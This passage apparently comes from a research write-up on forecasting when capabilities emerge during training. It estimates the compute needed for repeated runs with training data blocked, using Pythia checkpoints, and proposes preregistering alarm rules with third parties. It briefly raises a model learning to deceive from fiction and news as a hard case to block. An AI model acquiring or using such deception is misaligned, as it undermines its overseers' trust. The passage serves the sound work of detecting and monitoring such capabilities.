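The compute needed to repeat training runs depends on when the capability forms. Pythia's jump comes within the first 1,000 of its 143,000 training steps. Thirty runs that stop at step 1,500 would take 45,000 steps, about a third of one full run. The 299 blocked runs needed to bring the upper bound on false alarms down to 1% would take about as much compute as three full runs. That is a lot but not unreasonable, and a developer could do most of it on smaller models. For a capability that forms near the end of training, each repeat would take almost as much compute as the original run.

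Capabilities that nobody understands well are also harder to block. A model could learn to deceive from fiction, news, forum arguments and many other kinds of text, and removing all of them would produce a very different model. If the alarm didn't go off in that model, the reason might be the missing text rather than the missing capability.

Outsiders also can't check a forecast without checkpoints, and a company may not want to release the ones it has saved. It could still register the alarm rule with a third party before training, then publish the alarm's readings and the behavioural scores at each checkpoint. Readers could score the forecast from those numbers without the weights, although they would have to trust the company's measurements.
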